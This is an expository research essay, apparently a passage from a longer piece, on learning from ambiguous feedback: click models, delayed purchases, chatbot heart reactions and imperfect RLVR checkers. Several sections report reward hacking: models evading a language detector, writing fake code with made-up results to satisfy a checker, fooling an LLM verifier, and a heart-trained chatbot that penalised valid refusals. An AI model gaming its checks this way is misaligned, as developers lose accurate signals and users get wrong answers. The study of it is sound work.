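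The paper's own algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. It changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

f ∇log π(a|x),

where f is the feedback. Any positive feedback makes the action more likely, however weak it is, and silence changes nothing. This is the basic policy-gradient update with the teacher's feedback in place of the reward. If the teacher's feedback matches the advantage, the teacher has already subtracted the learner's average performance as a baseline, and the paper proves that the policy converges to a local optimum. One of the researchers used COACH to train the wheeled robot in five behaviors, each in less than two minutes.

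COACH suits an owner who praises the robot less because it has improved. It learns nothing from the silence of a reward-focused trainer, which I-SABL could use as evidence of an error. Choosing between them requires knowing why the owner has gone silent, and silence alone doesn't show whether the owner is satisfied or has left the room.

A robot could test whether its owner is paying attention by making a deliberate mistake. Loftin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave more feedback when the learner made errors. Suppose an attentive owner presses "wrong" after nine errors in ten. If the robot misplaces two mugs, there is only a 1% chance that this owner would stay silent both times, so two silences are strong evidence that the owner isn't paying attention. If the owner has only a "good" button, they can't object to the mistakes, so the robot would have to see whether praise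 returns when it goes back to putting mugs in the cupboard.

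## What missing clicks and praise show in deployed products

The people who trained virtual dogs knew they were teaching, but people using a search engine or chatbot are usually trying to get something done, and any feedback they give is a by-product. Records from these products show whether the crediting rate varies between actions in ordinary use, and when a developer can measure it.

### Unclicked results that nobody saw

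A search engine records a 1 when a user clicks a result and a 0 otherwise. A 0 may mean that the user looked at the result and wasn't interested, or that the user never got that far down the page. The usual way to separate the two is the position-based click model, which *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) calls simple, effective and still relevant:

P(click) = P(examined | position) × P(attractive | query, item).

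The first factor corresponds to q and the second to p. The crediting rate depends on the position rather than the item, but search engines put the items they already score highly at the top. Those items therefore also have the highest crediting rates in the logs, and a learner that counts every missing click as a rejection will tend to confirm the existing order.

Suppose a recipe site always shows a soup first and a curry fifth. Visitors examine the first position 80% of the time and the fifth 20% of the time. The soup attracts 30% of the people who see it, and the curry attracts 50%.

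| Click rate | In first position | In fifth position |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Curry | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the order never changes, the site records only click rates of 0.24 for the soup and 0.10 for the curry. The same rates would arise if visitors examined both positions 80% of the time and only one in eight liked the curry. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in a common family of click models when each document appears in only one position.

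Suppose the site swaps the two recipes for a random sample of visitors. The soup's click rate falls from 0.24 to 0.06. Its appeal is the same in both positions, so visitors must examine the fifth position a quarter as often as the first. Dividing the curry's 0.10 by a quarter gives an expected click rate of 0.40 in first position, compared with the soup's 0.24, so the curry is the better recipe. The curry's two click rates give the same ratio, which is a check on the model.

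The swaps reveal only this ratio. Visitors might always examine the first position and find the recipes less attractive than assumed here, but the site can rank the recipes without knowing that. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) notes that the swap can happen with any fixed probability, so a site can keep it rare. The household robot can't use this method because its owner's attention depends on the place the robot chooses, and that choice is the robot's action, so it can't swap the cupboard and the desk while keeping the action the same.

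Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the engine swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The lowest examination rate they estimated was about 12% of the rate at the top. They then trained a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks, weighting each click by 1 divided by the examination rate of its position, so a click at the least-examined position counted about eight times as much as one at the top. The new ranking significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned one.

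Their method doesn't require interpreting missing clicks, because the error it minimizes depends only on where the relevant results rank, and weighted clicks are enough to estimate that. In simulations, as the number of clicks grew, the method approached the quality of a ranking trained on complete relevance ratings, while a ranking trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved. With few clicks, however, the unweighted version did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can dominate the weighted version's result.

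The position-based model assumes that once people have looked at an item, its position doesn't affect whether they click it. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) tested this on carousels, the sideways-scrolling rows common on streaming services. The order of the rows was random on every screen, so each row position had the same mix of items on average. Contrary to the assumption, people who looked at an item clicked at different rates depending on which row it was in.

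This would do little harm if position multiplied every item's clicks by the same factor, since swaps would measure that factor together with examination. But if a high position helps weak items more than strong ones, the ratio will differ between items, so no single correction per position will be right for all of them.

Eye tracking can also remove the ambiguity. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) treats an unclicked item as unattractive if the user looked at it and as unknown if they didn't. For sites that can neither track eyes nor swap results, *Unidentified and Confounded?* proves that similar documents in different positions can approximately substitute for swaps, provided relevance changes smoothly with the documents' features.

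### Purchases that have not happened yet

For many advertisers the reward is a purchase, which may come anywhere from a few milliseconds to months after the click, according to *Display advertising* (2017). *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that until a purchase happens, the advertiser can't distinguish someone who will buy later from someone who never will.

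Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, adds a second model that predicts the delay. Let p be the chance that a person eventually buys, and F(t) the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t. If no purchase has arrived by then, the chance that one is still to come is

p[1 − F(t)] / [1 − pF(t)].

This is the formula for an ambiguous zero with F(t) in place of q. The crediting rate starts at 0 and rises over time. Suppose 10% of people who click eventually buy, and half of the remaining buyers do so each day.

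| Days since the click | Buyers who have bought | Chance that a missing purchase is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.4% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.09% |

The advertiser can safely count a missing purchase as a failure after a week. If only an hour has passed, it is too early to tell, and Chapelle's model in effect discards the example.

Because every purchase eventually arrives, a known delay distribution gives q and so resolves the ambiguity. The advertiser can measure F(t) on old clicks, for which nearly all purchases have arrived, and apply it to new ones. Suppose an ad got 100 clicks a week ago and 100 yesterday, and these have led to 15 purchases so far. The two groups count as about 99 and 50 complete trials, so the purchase rate is 15/149, or about 10%. Dividing by all 200 clicks would give only 7.5%.

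*Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) studies a contextual bandit that must choose ads while purchases are still coming in. A 2017 model by Vernade and others assumed that the learner knows the delay distribution, but the 2018 algorithm doesn't need it. It waits a fixed number of rounds, m, and then counts a missing purchase as 0, even if the purchase arrives later.

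If a share τ of purchases arrives within m rounds, every ad's estimated value shrinks toward τ times its true value, but the order of the ads stays the same. The algorithm also enlarges its exploration bonus because purchases from recent ads may still arrive. Its regret bound is proportional to 1/τ and grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T. For a bandit with K actions, Vernade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(TK/τ). If only a quarter of the purchases arrive in time, this minimum doubles compared with when all of them do, while the bound for their algorithm quadruples. They suspect that this last bound is too pessimistic.

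Setting m to twice the average delay ensures that at least half of the purchases arrive in time. A longer wait catches more purchases, but the algorithm has to store more unfinished rounds, and the outcomes of recent rounds are less certain.

This assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the ad, which may be false for real products. Suppose 10% of the people who click on a sofa eventually buy it, compared with 8% for a lamp. If 40% of sofa buyers and 90% of lamp buyers decide within a day, a one-day limit records a purchase rate of 4% for the sofa and 7.2% for the lamp, so the learner ranks the lamp higher. The crediting rate here varies with the action, but a longer wait corrects the ranking.

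### Hearts on a chatbot's answers

Waiting longer for feedback doesn't help when users never meant to give praise. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and they counted all the others as zeros.

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model for predicting hearts scored a response with a heart above one without in about 85% of random pairs. The model also scored ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tried these versions on real users. A large collection of missing hearts was enough to predict which version would get more hearts, even though a single missing heart is almost useless as evidence.

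The researchers then used the reward model in training, alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took the rate of heart reactions from 0.1% to 0.128%. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score, which comes from the model trained on annotators' judgements, fell as that rate rose.

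The chatbot also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation.

These goodbyes are weaker evidence about the crediting rate than they seem. Conversations that go well tend to end with both a goodbye and a heart, so the crediting rate may depend on the context rather than the word. The log has only one answer at each point in a conversation, so the reward model had to compare answers across conversations and could attribute the user's good mood to the word "bye". Comparing several answers to the same message would have avoided this problem.

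Refusals are a clearer case of praise that depends on the action. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals, since users tend not to react positively to them. Suppose that for some kind of risky request, refusing is right nine times in ten and complying is right one time in ten. Suppose also that users give a heart to one correct refusal in 10,000 and one correct answer in 1,000. A million refusals would then get 90 hearts and a million answers would get 100, so the learner would choose to comply. Filtering the training data hardly reduced the problem, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward. Even so, safety violations on test prompts rose from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions trained on hearts.

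The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so some wrong answers must get hearts. The simple model with p and q rules this out.

Users may have been right to prefer the warmer chatbot. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where a friendly tone may be part of a good answer. People who left more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week, although people who already liked it could be more inclined to do both. Praise clearly depends on things other than accuracy and helpfulness, but whether those things count as part of an answer's quality depends partly on how the developer defines quality.

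A developer with a definition in mind could estimate the crediting rate without planting 100,000 known answers. Raters would judge a sample of responses with hearts and a random sample of all responses. By Bayes' rule,

q = P(heart) × P(correct | heart) / P(correct).

If 0.1% of responses get a heart, and raters approve 95% of those with hearts and 80% of all responses, then q, the chance that a response raters would approve gets a heart, is about 0.12%. The log gives the share of responses with hearts almost exactly, so rating 200 responses with hearts and 200 drawn from all responses would give q a typical error of about 4% of its value. Repeating this for refusals, cheerful answers and plain ones would show how much q varies. The estimates would still depend on the raters' judgement, which Han and colleagues wanted to avoid because annotators may not share users' priorities.

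### Complaints in chat logs

Users also comment on answers in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. Praise was rare and negative feedback was common, especially in later messages. Chat users therefore behave more like the punishment-focused trainers who were scarce in the dog studies, probably because people who still need an answer have a reason to object, while those who have one gain little by praising it. If so, when a user's next message contains no complaint, that is weak evidence that the answer was acceptable.

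How often users give feedback depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Sharma et al. (2026) cite a data set in which only 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any. Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of the later messages in long conversations, but they included rephrased requests and requests for missing details. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the same conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages they had labelled by hand, so a log built this way would miss most feedback.

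Praise in these logs often had little to do with how good the answer was. On LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make the model break its rules, and users praised it for going along. This fits Meta's finding about refusals, since users rewarded compliance when refusing would have been correct. On WildChat, a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, prompts that led to praise were on average the best written.

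Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, using either the complaint or the original request alone, and trained two smaller models on the rewrites. Training on answers written with the complaint gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, but lower scores in all four on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and harder. In direct comparisons on LMSYS data, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time, or 48% when the complaint was included in its input.

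In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that results like these come from flawed evaluation. They inserted known errors into good answers and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback. They repeated the test with real complaints.

| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
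| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then judged which of two revisions was better, one written with feedback and one without. For Gemini's revisions of the inserted errors, it chose the one without feedback 38% of the time and the one with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest tied. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 55% of the time for inserted errors and 34% for real complaints. It did worst on problems that a similar model couldn't fix unaided, and it tended to favor changes in style over changes in content.

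This is a good reason to distrust the direct comparisons in the earlier study. It doesn't settle whether training on complaints helps, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. Their evidence from real complaints is also weaker than it looks, because the automatic check on whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on those complaints (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It agreed well with them on inserted errors (0.81).

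In a smaller test, a bare statement that an answer was wrong still raised the share of inserted errors fixed, from 86.3% to 89.7% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 59.5% for Qwen. But that statement was always true in the test, whereas a missing heart usually doesn't mean the answer was wrong.

Even an explicit complaint can follow a correct answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their filter classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that would apply to everyone asking the same question.

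### Feedback while the agent is working

Silence matters less when users respond to most actions. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) trained a program to play CerealBar, a game in which two players collect cards together. A person types instructions, watches the program carry them out, and can press a positive or negative button at any time. Each move affects what the program sees next, but they treated the task as a contextual bandit by training only on immediate rewards.

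Users gave feedback on about 63% of actions. One version of the program discarded the rest, which had the same effect as recording them as 0 because its policy-gradient update had no baseline. A second version gave an action without feedback the reward of the next action that had one, up to eight steps later, since a user may wait to see where a turn leads. Together with some rules for removing likely mistakes, this gave 82% of actions a reward without making the rewards less accurate. The second version learned slightly faster. In the third round of training it carried out 80.3% of instructions correctly, compared with 78.1% for the first version, but the first soon caught up.

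In a longer experiment with 46,573 instructions, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Users had also adapted to the program, so the researchers later ran the first and last versions side by side without telling users which was which. The first scored 70.4% and the last 83.6%.

CerealBar users praised the program more often as it improved. The share of its actions that got positive feedback rose from 45% to 60%, while the share that got negative feedback fell from 10% to 5%, so fewer actions got no feedback. The opposite happened with Cobot. CerealBar users knew that their feedback would train the program, and they shared a score with it in the game, which may have kept them giving feedback.

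Suhr and Artzi also tested a version that discarded all negative feedback. By the fourth round it was correct 76.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the version that used both buttons and passed rewards back to actions that had received no feedback. But its users could still press the negative button, and they might have used the positive one differently if it had been their only choice.

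## When a checker rejects correct answers

CerealBar users left some of the program's actions without feedback. An automatic checker scores every answer, so a 0 never comes from a distracted user. But the checker can still give a correct answer a 0, so the 0 a language model gets, like the household robot's, doesn't show whether the answer was wrong.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer, compares it with a reference answer, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs the model's program on a set of unit tests. This needs no human judges, but the reward can be wrong if the comparison is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a checker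 that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" match only if someone has written a rule for converting units.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for this kind of training, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

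advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a share m of the answers in a group get a reward of 1, each of those has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), and each answer with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −√(m/(1 − m)). The table works this out for a group of eight answers.

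| Answers in the group | Accepted | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 correct | 8 | 0 | – |
| 8 correct | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers are correct and the checker accepts them, their rewards are equal, so there is no update. If the checker rejects one of them, that answer gets a penalty seven times as large as the boost for each of the others. When only one answer is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. If the checker had accepted it, that answer would have had an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

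False negatives therefore have opposite effects on easy and hard questions. On easy questions, they produce updates where there should be none. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers at random would reject at least one of eight correct answers 70% of the time. Random rejections penalize all correct answers equally, so the penalties cancel out over many groups and only add noise. But if the checker always rejects answers written in words, the penalties add up, and the model learns to stop writing answers that way.

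False negatives reduce the number of updates a model gets from hard questions. Suppose a model gets a question right 5% of the time. With a perfect checker, 34% of its groups of eight answers contain at least one reward of 1. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers, only 18% do. Some developers also drop groups in which every answer has the same reward, since these produce no update. False negatives can lead them to drop a hard question the model has just solved and keep an easy one it has already mastered.

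### How often checkers reject correct answers

The audit that found 38.5% of rejected answers to be correct is from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). A language model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. The researchers kept the 226,000 correctly formatted answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had rejected. Two other language models then judged these answers, and both considered 87,000 of them correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

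The checker most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the reference contained ordinary language. The next most common causes were formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

The 38.5% is the share of zeros that followed correct answers, not the share of correct answers that got a zero. The model gave about a million answers. If the checker correctly accepted nearly all of the remaining three quarters, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 correct answers, or 10%.

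Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set of problems. The share of correct answers accepted, called recall, is the crediting rate q. In their October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi put average recall at 86% to 93% on mathematics and 35% to 58% on general science questions.

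Recall also fell as the models answering the questions got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers rules have trouble recognizing. So q falls as the correctness rate p rises, and both changes make a zero a less reliable sign of a wrong answer. If a model is right half the time and the checker credits 95% of its correct answers, 5% of the zeros follow correct answers. If the model improves to 90% and the crediting rate falls to 86%, 56% of the zeros follow correct answers.

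Much of the problem comes from how developers set up the checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four set-ups were given the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference, and accepted between 54% and 95% of them. For one set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have been able to handle.

Other kinds of checker are more prone to accept wrong answers than to reject correct ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests written by people often accept wrong programs because they cover too few cases. But in one audit, 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to fill these gaps were defective and rejected a known correct program.

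### What random rejections do to training

Random rejections weaken the learning signal without changing its direction, as they did when the robot's owner credited every place at the same rate. To include false positives, let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and w = 1 − q the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward is then 1 − w for a correct answer and f for a wrong one, so the difference between them is

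1 − f − w.

With a perfect checker, this factor is 1. If it is negative, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the unit test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs at each setting.

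| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | 1 − f − w | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

When the checker rejected 70% of correct answers, the model still improved, but by 3.2 percentage points instead of 8. The model did worse when the checker accepted 70% of wrong answers, even though the factor was the same.

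This difference could come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is (1 − f − w) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. We can use their formula to compare the two kinds of error on questions of different difficulty.

| Share of answers that are correct | Perfect checker | 70% of correct answers rejected | 70% of wrong answers accepted |
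|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

False negatives leave a signal twice as strong as false positives do on hard questions, but they are much more damaging on easy ones. The model in this experiment solved no more than about a fifth of the problems, so most of the questions were hard for it.

That may also explain a conflicting result. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two smaller models on grade-school math problems and found that accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. The formula predicts this if those models got most problems right. But the experiments also differed in subject and model, so question difficulty is only one possible explanation.

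### Does more training make up for the rejections?

Rad and colleagues argue that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result, as long as 1 − f − w is positive. If that value is 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. Their theory also predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of learning most. Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as much training would leave a hundredth of the errors, compared with a tenth if there are any false negatives.

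Their experiment can't confirm that training with noise reaches the same final result, because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this prediction by having the model give more answers per question. The gap in accuracy persisted, and each increase in computation helped less than the one before. The final result also depends on the noise when developers penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, because noise weakens the rewards and makes this penalty relatively stronger.

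Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random rejections with rejections that depend on how the model writes its answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they could check every answer exactly. In two of the settings, the checker rejected correct answers depending on whether they contained a symbol that marks the start of a formula. The table shows how often each model's first attempt was correct after 500 training steps.

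| Correct answers that the checker rejected | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 50%, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| All with the formula symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| All without the formula symbol | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Egashira and colleagues say both kinds of rejection delay training but have little effect on the final result. That fits Qwen, which lost at most 1.5 points. But OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the checker randomly rejected half its correct answers, so its delay was longer than the training run.

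Other experiments show that tolerance for noise varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards were flipped for 30% of the questions.

Results from Qwen models need particular caution, and 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. If a model can improve this much with rewards that carry no information, its improvement with a noisy checker is weak evidence that the checker's errors are harmless.

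### Models that learn the accepted format

When the checker rejected every correct answer containing the formula symbol, both models learned to leave it out and lost almost nothing. The crediting rate here depended on the action, and the same kind of dependence could lead the household robot to prefer the worse place. The robot could not get more praise for the cupboard by putting the mug there differently, but a language model can often give the same correct answer in a form the checker accepts. That form has both the highest accuracy and the highest average reward.

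Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme version in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, almost all correct answers got a 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but after a longer delay.

This training worked as measured by correct answers, but a model that answers in Chinese would fail English-speaking users, and the reward does not reflect this. Smaller changes could also matter. If a model stops explaining its results because the checker accepts only bare numbers, its accuracy may rise while its answers become less useful.

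Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a subject, training has no useful signal in that subject, so performance there can at best plateau. They didn't test this, but it follows from the group calculation, since a group with only zero rewards never produces an update. Mixing in easier subjects wouldn't add a signal for the rejected one, although skills learned in them might carry over.

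Systematic false positives did much more damage in the same experiments. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", Qwen learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. A model whose correct answers are rejected has a reason to look for another correct approach, but one that is rewarded for wrong answers can earn rewards without being correct.

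### Checking the rejected answers again

Since rule-based checkers are almost always right when they accept an answer, only their rejections need a second check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and the first checker accepts 86% of the correct ones. A second, slower checker then has to examine only the 31 rejected answers. This is the same idea as asking the robot's owner about its zeros, except that the owner can tire of the questions.

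TinyV, from Xu and colleagues, is a small language model that provides this second check. During training with Prime Verifier alone, an average of about 20% of the answers were correct but marked wrong. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer in the groups for 50% of questions, while a more careful check reduced that to 35%. Without a second check, the model being trained would have learned nothing from 30% of the questions it seemed to have failed completely.

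According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The developers didn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues tested a similar combination. On one set of problems, their second checker accepted half of the correct answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because it examined only the rejections, more than 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. The trained model's average score was 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the rule-based checker alone, and the gap didn't shrink with more training. On general science questions, where the rule-based checker accepted only 47% of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Adding the second checker made training take 25.7% longer.

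A more accurate second checker isn't always better for training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one that recognized more of the wrongly rejected answers, but the model trained with it reached an average score of only 55.6. That model had learned to fool the checker, so its recorded reward kept rising after its real accuracy stopped improving. In separate tests, simple patterns such as empty characters or meaningless text could fool this type of checker. Checkers that give a verdict directly, without writing out their reasoning first, were much harder to fool.

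The second check therefore replaces some false negatives with false positives. This is worthwhile if the false positives are rare and the model can't learn to produce them. Measuring the second checker's accuracy before training doesn't show whether the model can learn to produce them, because the model's answers change as it learns what the checker accepts.

### Correcting the update

The developer can also leave the zeros as they are and correct the updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes two ways to do this. The backward correction turns each reward into an estimate of what a perfect checker would have given. With the error rates above, a reward r becomes

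(r − f) / (1 − f − w).

On average, the corrected reward equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Computing it requires both of the checker's error rates, and dividing by a small factor makes the updates noisy. If the checker rejects 90% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, the factor is 0.1, so each reward of 1 becomes 10.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives different weights to answers with a 1 and answers with a 0 so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards. In the basic policy-gradient method, we can do this with a weight of 1 − q for a 1 and −q for a 0. A correct answer gets a 1 with probability q, so its average weight is

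q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0.

The average weight for a wrong answer is f − q, which is negative whenever the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the push away from wrong answers, so the developer doesn't need to know it.

These weights are the reward minus a baseline of q, the average reward of a model that is always right. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, which was already correct when q is constant, so the correction can only affect how large and how noisy the updates are. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

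GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes any change of scale, so rewards of 0 and 10 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalization.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, researchers send about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model, which checks whether they were correct. Repeating the estimate shows how the rate changes as the model being trained improves.

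Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial rejections based on the answer's format. This large gain is somewhat surprising, because the correction assumes that the checker is equally likely to reject every correct answer. With real checkers, the two corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a related method, which estimates the error rates of learned reward models from labelled answers, and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

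The forward correction fails when the reference answers are wrong. In one study in the synthesis, researchers replaced the references with the model's own wrong answers, and the correction didn't help even with the true error rates. On a question with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong one that matches, so the factor 1 − f − w is negative for that question. An average over all questions doesn't show which references are wrong. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the references.

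### When a zero is reliable and a one is not

With some checkers, the zeros are more reliable than the ones. A program that fails a valid unit test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still contain errors. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance before training a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Problems | Checker | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accepted answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that the checker rejected |
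|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few unit tests | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| TACO | A few unit tests | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| ZebraLogic | Rules of the puzzle | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| OlympiadBench | A language model looking for errors | 96% | 46% | 13% |

The method, NOPO, learns only from answers that received zero reward. It makes these rejected answers less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. Two rules limit the penalties. The first shrinks the penalty for an answer once the model has become less likely to give it than the original model was. At one setting, the penalty has a weight of 1 if the answer is as likely as before, 0.67 if it is half as likely, and 0.18 if it is a tenth as likely.

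Second, NOPO multiplies the penalties by the share of answers in the group that the checker accepted. If it accepted two of eight answers, the other six get a quarter of the usual penalty. If it accepted none, there is no update. Without this rule, the model would learn to avoid its failed answers with no sign of a better alternative, and might just find new ways to fail. NOPO therefore still uses the accepted answers, but only by counting them.

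Averaged over five problem sets, the original model solved 46.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. But on a single attempt, GRPO was clearly better.

| Attempts per problem (CodeContests) | Original model | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO made the model more likely to repeat a solution that works, but reduced the variety of its solutions. NOPO preserved more of that variety, so the model solved more problems when it had many attempts. NOPO therefore suits a developer who can test hundreds of programs and keep the best, while GRPO is better for a user who gets only one answer. NOPO also gained least where the checker found few errors. With a larger model on OlympiadBench, where the checker caught only 9% of the wrong answers, GRPO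 did slightly better even with 16 attempts.

NOPO would be a poor choice for a checker like the one in the TinyV audit, because nearly four in ten penalties would fall on correct answers. That checker's ones are more reliable than its zeros. A developer can choose a method that suits the more reliable reward, but finding out which one that is requires checking a sample of both ones and zeros.

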